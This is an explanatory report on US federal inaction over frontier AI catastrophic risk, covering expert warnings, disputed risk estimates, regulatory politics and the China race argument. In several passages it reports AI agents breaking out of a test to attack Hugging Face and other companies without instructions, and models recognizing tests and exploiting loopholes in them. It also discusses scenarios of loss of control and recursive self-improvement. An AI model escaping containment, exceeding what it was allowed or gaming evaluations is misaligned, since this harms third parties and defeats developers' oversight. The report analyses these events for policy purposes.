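# Why the US federal government has struggled to respond to expert warnings about frontier AI risk

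## The warnings, and what the federal government has done about them

Since 2023, AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies have warned that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The events they describe include an epidemic from a pathogen built with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that cripples a country, and an AI system that its makers can no longer stop. Many of those giving these warnings also build and sell the systems. At the start of December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to take any specific steps against the risk, though two administrations had issued orders, collected pledges and set up offices, and Congress had held hearings.

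### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, meaning that the same system can write software, answer a medical question and draft a letter. Because "most capable" is hard to define in law, several bills in Congress instead use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, with the threshold at 10^26. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

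Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system will cause mass death or very large damage, either through human misuse or through its own behavior. There is no agreed threshold for the number of deaths or the dollar amount of damage, and each bill sets its own.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that there must be no clear way to regain control, so a program that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not qualify. They judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

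Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. People use the phrase in two ways, which causes some confusion. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses it for the finished loop, which the industry had not reached in August because humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applies it to a process that he thinks has already begun, which is compatible with the loop being unfinished.

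### The warnings in order

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Meta's executives did not sign, as the announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, points out. The center kept the statement to one sentence so that people with different views could sign it together. As a result, the signers asked government for nothing that an agency or a committee could carry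 out.

"Warning" may be slightly too strong a word for the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The front matter lists China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among the nominators, but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. Because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about harm arrives slowly, a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing had become less reliable because models more often recognize a test and exploit loopholes in it, so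 a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

The first of these warnings with a concrete request to Washington was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers on the first day; the software developer Willison later gave it as 1,324. Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By the next day both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's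 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask it to slow AI down, though some of the coverage blurred this distinction. The aim was to have the "option to buy time" (letter quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signers went to the government because of competition, since no company believes it can risk slowing down alone.

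In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned, writing on social media that the two companies professed deep concern while speeding toward "superhuman systems that can hack anything". The reporters Sanger and Volz, who quote him, write that this jolted Congress, with Democrats and some Republicans proposing investigations and Democrats suggesting a select committee on AI. In the passage they quote, Coxon accuses his employers but makes no request to government. Around the same time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. Sanger and Volz write that nobody can know whether that figure is right.

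In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

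His plan has three steps, and each gives government a different job:

- Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that someone can check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
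- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei was not proposing a halt to training, and he did not expect Congress to act quickly. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws takes time and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Altman and Elon Musk both voiced support.

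The most detailed warning followed on 28 September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what an "intelligence explosion" would be and what governments should do beforehand. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, alongside economists, a philosopher and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The same day, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported the paper as a warning from AI pioneers. The plain-language summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, addresses heads of government by title.

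An intelligence explosion is AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances fit into months or less. It would come from a feedback loop. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The workforce could be very large because a developer can run many copies of a system at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. There is some evidence that AI systems are already adding to the research workforce. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, though this is the company's own measurement.

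Diminishing returns push the other way, because in most sciences each further advance takes more labor than the last. A quantity called the returns to research effort, written *r*, expresses the balance once AI has taken over all of the research work:

- if *r* is below 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

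Earlier work by Ho and Whitfill on three subfields of AI put the central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears, though Chan and colleagues concede that one might. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody has enough data to settle whether experiments do need more.

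They see three dangers if it happens anyway: new capabilities arrive faster than society can prepare for them, people lose the oversight and skill they need to keep control, and whoever holds the strongest systems escapes the ordinary checks on power. They ask governments to consider requiring frontier developers to report standard measures of how far they have automated their research, and placing independent auditors inside some companies, as bank supervisors already work inside banks. They also want governments to prepare ways to pace or pause automated research and to write emergency plans now. But they warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favors.

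In November Amodei went further and outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. As thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

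### What Washington did

How much a federal measure matters depends on its legal form. A statute, which is a law passed by Congress, can oblige private companies to act, and it lasts until Congress changes it, unless it expires or a court strikes it down. An agency rule can also bind companies, but an agency may write one only where a statute gives it the power, and normally only after publishing a draft and taking comments. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create powers that no statute gives, and the next president can revoke it. A company can drop a voluntary commitment without legal penalty. An executive order can also use powers from an existing statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results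 of their safety tests. This requirement had legal force, but it depended on the order, which President Trump revoked on the first day of his second term.

| Date | Measure | Binding on frontier developers? | Still in force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies pledge safety testing at the White House | No | Yes, on paper |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) on AI safety | In part: a duty to report | No: Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
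| November 2023 | Commerce Department announces an AI Safety Institute, since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No: it tests models by agreement | Yes, as CAISI |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Trump) tells agencies to review and undo Biden-era AI measures | No | Yes |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, the administration's policy program | No | Yes, as policy |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 (Trump) directs agencies to contest state AI laws | No | Yes |
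| Summer 2026 | Executive order inviting developers to submit new models for a 30-day review | No | Yes |
| September 2026 | Hotline with China for reporting AI incidents | No | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on internal and outside reviews | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force | No | Yes |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips abroad | Not on model safety: it concerns access to chips | Yes |

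Only one measure in the table imposed a safety-related duty on frontier developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The review that Trump set up in the summer of 2026 is voluntary for companies, and Sanger and Volz note that it does not cover open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The voluntary measures have had some effect, or are at least consistent with what companies were already doing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei credits the White House accord with urging the whole industry to take similar steps.

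"Failure to respond" therefore means only that no binding federal duty requires frontier developers to assess, disclose or limit catastrophic risk. Officials have acknowledged the danger. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI names AI that builds new AI as a key concern. Congress has held hearings, with alarmed statements from both parties, and the White House has collected promises. Ordinary federal law still applies to these companies, and states such as California have passed AI laws. Whether the absence of a federal duty is a mistake is a separate question, since a government might decline to act because it doubts the warnings or expects bad rules to do more harm than no rules.

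The timing of the warnings also affects how harshly to judge the federal government. The first warning is three and a half years old, but neither it nor the international report proposed anything specific for Congress to enact. At the start of December, the employees' request was four months old and the paper by Chan and colleagues barely two, and there had been an election since. But individual executives had asked for rules much earlier. Amodei links to his July 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee as an example of his company's case for regulation.

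Congress had not passed a law to close the gap by 1 December 2026. In early October, the NPR story *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, carried by KUNR, reported that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating the use or development of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, describes drafts, negotiations and a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, but no enacted law on frontier models. The measures with momentum in the outgoing Congress were limits on chip sales to China, which members of both parties hoped to attach to the annual defense bill but which would place no safety duty on American developers.

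The new Congress takes office in January 2027 with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In anticipation, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is already reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California. Such a bill could pass the House on Democratic votes alone. It would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

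## Why the warnings are disputed, and who disputes them

AI experts' estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe range from well under 1% to 50% or more, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Officials can therefore cite a well-qualified researcher for almost any position, and nobody can prove them wrong in advance, which gives them a respectable reason to wait.

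### How far apart the estimates are

The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to every author it can reach from six leading publication venues. One question asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 2023 answers from 1,321 researchers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

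AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had changed much less, to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. With three versions of the question combined, about half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

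Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that their framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that the invitation does not mention risk, that about 95% of people who answer the first question finish the survey, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer, 5%. The response rate was only 15%, falling to 10% in the next round.

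These replies answer fairly well the objection that the sample was full of worried people. They do less to show that anyone in it can estimate the risk. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team had no clear explanation for the gap. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough.

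The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% in a slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, and 1% in a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best people.

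The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. So the disagreement is less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether that harm could threaten civilization.

Estimates of the risk vary partly because definitions of catastrophe differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over three rounds, found that they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe enough series of cyberattacks could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

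Individual researchers often give higher risk estimates than the surveys. Evan Hubinger estimates more than 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind estimates at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two of the highest estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

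| Source of the estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2100 | 0.08%; 2% (medians) |
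| Forecasting Research Institute experts, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2100 | 1%; 10% (medians) |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Above 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams, as reported | Human extinction | About 2029 | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Debate has not brought the two camps much closer. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with prizes, in which subject experts and superforecasters debated a range of global risks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped for a consensus and mostly did not get one. By the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

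The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's short-term predictions and finds that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the experts had given a 25% chance to the result that models reached, and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%. This is some evidence against the lowest risk estimates, though predicting a test score is very different from predicting a catastrophe.

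### What the disputed number does to a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and a proposed rule would cut its probability by a tenth. The rule's expected benefit is then $10 trillion times the probability of the catastrophe without the rule.

- If the probability is 10%, the rule lowers it to 9%. One percentage point of $100 trillion is $1 trillion.
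- If the probability is 0.01%, the rule lowers it to 0.009%. The benefit is $1 billion.

Now let the rule cost $100 billion in compliance and delayed products. It is a bargain in the first case and a waste in the second, and it breaks even at a probability of exactly 1%. The institute's median expert lands on that line for 2030 if progress is rapid and far below it if progress is slow. Two officials can therefore agree on the value of human life, the cost of the rule and how well it works, and still vote differently because they trust different forecasters. (The one-tenth is also invented. Nobody has measured how much a disclosure law or an audit would reduce the risk.)

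Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this way of deciding. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, and a physicist can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no settled theory for predicting one. In their view, writing "10%" in the formula makes a guess look more reliable than it is. This is a strong objection to the calculation, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%, and an official who does nothing also risks being wrong.

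### Acting early or waiting

A government can usually let a technology cause some harm, study it and then write rules. The argument for precaution is that this method fails if the first big accident causes extinction. Sanger and Volz recall the "1 percent doctrine" that Vice President Dick Cheney developed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, out of fear that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. It held that the government had to act even on a remote risk if the consequences were bad enough. Hubinger's figure is ten times the doctrine's 1 percent threshold.

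The doctrine's obvious weakness is that it gives no weight to the harm that acting could do. The same reasoning helped justify invading Iraq in search of weapons that were not there. It can also be used against regulation, since someone can always name a 1% chance that a rule leads to disaster, for example by giving China a lead.

Those who favor regulatory restraint argue that a rule's burden is fairly certain, while its benefit depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed. Delaying AI would also postpone medicines and other useful products. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts predict that AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Statutes are also hard to repeal, and evidence about AI improves every year, so waiting may be worthwhile.

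The value of research depends on when it provides an answer. For example, an official considering the same $100 billion rule might think a 10% risk and a 0.01% risk equally likely, each spread evenly over ten years. Adopting the rule now would gain $900 billion if the risk is 10% and lose $99 billion if it is 0.01%, an average gain of about $400 billion. If he waits a year and research shows which is correct, he would adopt the rule only if the risk is 10%. The delay would lose a tenth of the rule's benefit, so he would gain $800 billion in that case and nothing in the other, which also averages $400 billion.

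With these invented figures the result is a tie, but small changes would break it. Waiting is better if the danger lies mostly in later years or if the rule is expensive and hard to undo, and worse if the danger comes early or the year of research settles nothing. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the time for waiting has passed. He told Sanger and Volz that one can respond to exponential development only too early or too late, and that "the world has missed its chance to be too early".

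Even an official who doubts the warnings has reason to support a duty to report test results and accidents, because it imposes little burden and produces the evidence the official is waiting for. The case for holding off is much stronger for licenses and limits on training.

### Objections to the danger itself

Skeptics may fairly doubt new warnings about AI because past ones have a poor record. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused, and no catastrophe followed.

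This record does not refute Hubinger's claim, because the claim concerns systems that do not exist yet. Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could arise through recursive self-improvement. No number of years without a catastrophe could count against such a claim. But part of the concern is no longer speculative. In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies without instructions to do so. This shows that developers had lost track of what their own systems were doing, though not that such systems could take over the world.

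Narayanan and Kapoor make a more developed argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which separates invention from adoption. A new method can appear overnight, but companies need years to turn it into products, and organizations need longer to rearrange their work around those products, especially where mistakes can kill people. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. If AI spreads this way, society will have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary tools such as auditing, monitoring and restricted permissions to keep AI systems under control. They would rather strengthen defenses against hackers and pathogens than restrict who may build strong models, since restrictions concentrate power in a few companies.

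Slow adoption protects against dangers that arise through adoption, but it does little against others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in a developer's own test, and no customer had adopted them. Automated AI research would likewise happen inside a few companies, which would start using their own tools immediately. The essay also supports more regulation than some people who cite it do, including measures such as incident reporting.

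Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which he says leaves them with no proper understanding of the physical world, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. If he is right, the dangerous systems will have a design that nobody has invented yet, and rules written for today's models will regulate the wrong thing. He has long argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research.

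Many researchers share part of this view. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% thought human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 30.4% of this small group found it very plausible that a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years.

LeCun's argument is weakest where the danger does not require human-level intelligence. An AI system that can break into computer networks, or help a skilled person make a pathogen, may still be very bad at housework. Progress has also been faster than moderate expectations. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours.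 In May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

### Objections to the people who warn

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI "czar", accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the company they regulate. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter, said in a broadcast carried by the public television station TPT that people like Sacks often make this charge. The economics behind it are sound because compliance has fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and auditors that a startup cannot, and a developer who gives a model away has no revenue to pay for them.

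The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a version of this argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed an economist's account of American liquor laws, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban and bootleggers made money from it. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are the believers in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-protected cartel. This argument is stronger than an accusation of lying because it can hold even if most of those who warn are sincere.

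The cartel charge does not explain the surveys. AI Impacts polls published researchers, most of whom would gain nothing from a cartel, and Portfolio notes that employees of the frontier developers are probably underrepresented. The median estimate was already 5% in 2022, before most of the companies' lobbying. The charge is more convincing against a license that only five companies could obtain than against a duty that starts at 10^26 training operations, which exempts nearly every startup.

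Sacks told Fox News that Jacob Coxon's resignation was a coordinated media operation, according to Sanger and Volz. They also report that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up the latest fear. Security companies do sell more when people are afraid, but OpenAI, which had good reason to wish it were not true, confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

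Sacks also argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same (summarized in Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). On social media he told the companies' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR describes him as having backed the warnings, but given his other remarks the post reads more like a dare.

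Like the employees who signed the July letter, the companies say that none of them can risk slowing down alone. An agreement to slow down together could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output jointly. But Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Sacks agrees with him on this, though they agree on little else. Even so, self-restraint cannot replace a law, because a law would also cover companies that do not want to restrain themselves.

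House Speaker Mike Johnson has repeated Sacks' argument and added one about competence. He said in September that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules that it does not yet understand. Two earlier approaches to regulation support his argument, since a statute based on either would soon have been outdated. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during negotiations. The 2023 Biden order measured models by the number of operations used to train them, and within a year OpenAI had released models that gained much of their ability from extra computing while they answered.

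Congress can work around this by writing the duty into the statute, letting an agency update the technical thresholds, and giving the law an expiry date. But that would give the agency wide discretion, which many Republicans dislike. Waiting does not guarantee better drafting. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and a law written after an AI disaster would probably be just as hasty.

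Johnson decides which bills reach the House floor until January 2027, when a Democratic speaker takes over. His argument will then no longer be enough to block a House vote on a bill. It will still matter in the Senate, where Democrats need Republican votes, and to the president, who can veto a bill and has said that human extinction from AI does not concern him.

### What each side stands to gain

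Hardly anyone prominent in this dispute is disinterested.

| Person | View | Financial interest | Access to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Alarm serves incumbents; worried labs can slow down | Venture capitalist with AI investments | AI czar until early 2026; now co-chairs the president's science council |
| Andreessen | Alarm serves incumbents | His firm invests in AI startups | Scott Kupor, once a partner there, sits on the Super Intelligence Force |
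| Huang | The security industry stirred up the fear | Nvidia sells the chips that train frontier models | Meets the president directly |
| LeCun | Language models are not the path | Left Meta and founded a company that pursues another design | No federal post |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will spread slowly | Academics; authors of a book and a newsletter on AI | No federal post |
| Amodei | Danger is near; wants a federal law | Co-founder and part-owner of Anthropic | Testified to the Senate in 2023 |
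| Altman | Supports pacing | Heads OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares | Talks with White House officials |
| Musk | Risk as high as 20% | Owns a frontier developer | Close to Trump |
| Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade | Works for Anthropic | No federal post |
| Hinton | Risk of 10% to 20% | Left Google in 2023 | No federal post |
| Bengio | Severe risks need preparation | Professor; runs a nonprofit that researches safe AI | Chairs a report that governments commissioned |

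The skeptics with the most to lose from regulation also have the best access to the administration. Hinton and Bengio, who have the weakest financial motive among those giving warnings, hold no federal position. Most of the others giving warnings work for companies that are still building the systems they warn about.

Officials discount AI companies' warnings, with some reason. People usually believe a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, as when a tobacco scientist says that cigarettes kill. An AI company's warning is partly against its interest, because it may bring regulation or frighten customers. But it also advertises the product, since only a very powerful system could end the world. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as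 either a blunder or "fear marketing". Officials learn little from such warnings because a company might publish the same words whether it was frightened or calculating.

There is more to learn from AI companies' conduct, which has been mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after break-ins by their models. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators inside every company, but Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Manx Radio.

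Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the companies keep building frontier AI because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would build it first. He added that senior employees are the most worried. His explanation is plausible, requires no bad faith, and fits Coxon's account of his former colleagues, but a company with no intention of stopping would say the same thing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of a recorded interview to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

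## The argument that rules would hand the lead to China

Like the companies, officials fear that a less careful rival will get there first, in their case China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails, but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." In September, Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to KDLG's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, says that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence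 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Opponents of a planned federal review of new models had made the same argument in May.

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive military and economic power (empirical, though it is a forecast).
2. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does (empirical).
3. Safety rules slow American developers (empirical, and the easiest to measure).
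4. The delay would be long enough to cost the United States its lead (empirical).
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the catastrophes that the rules might prevent (a value judgment, which also depends on the disputed probabilities).

On this argument, rules endanger the country by handing China the lead. Politicians rarely mention how much delay the rules would cause, though the argument fails without that information. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, which would cause a far longer delay than an audit.

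### Two versions of the race

Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The American score comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

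| Assurance game | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a country does best to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections could change *p*, and therefore the American decision, without changing what either country wants.

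The danger of the race partly determines which table is right. If a catastrophe counts as 0 for both countries in the prisoner's dilemma, and *q* is the probability of a catastrophe if either country races, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*), compared with 3 for joint restraint. The game becomes an assurance game once *q* exceeds 25%, so it remains a prisoner's dilemma at the 10% that Hubinger treats as a minimum. But if racing alone without a catastrophe were worth 3.2 instead of 4, the threshold would be about 6%. These payoffs are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the risk of AI also tend to disagree about China.

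Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports Trump saying that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI). Trump also considers the danger manageable. Together these beliefs create a prisoner's dilemma. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University rejects the premise of a zero-sum contest in Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), but the Chinese state owns the newspaper, and a government that intended to race might say the same.

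### What a lead is worth, and what a rule would cost

Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Defense Department, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments both see advanced chips as "foundational to the future of military superiority". This belief explains how the two governments behave, but they could both be wrong. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years after 1945, but it did not gain lasting dominance from it.

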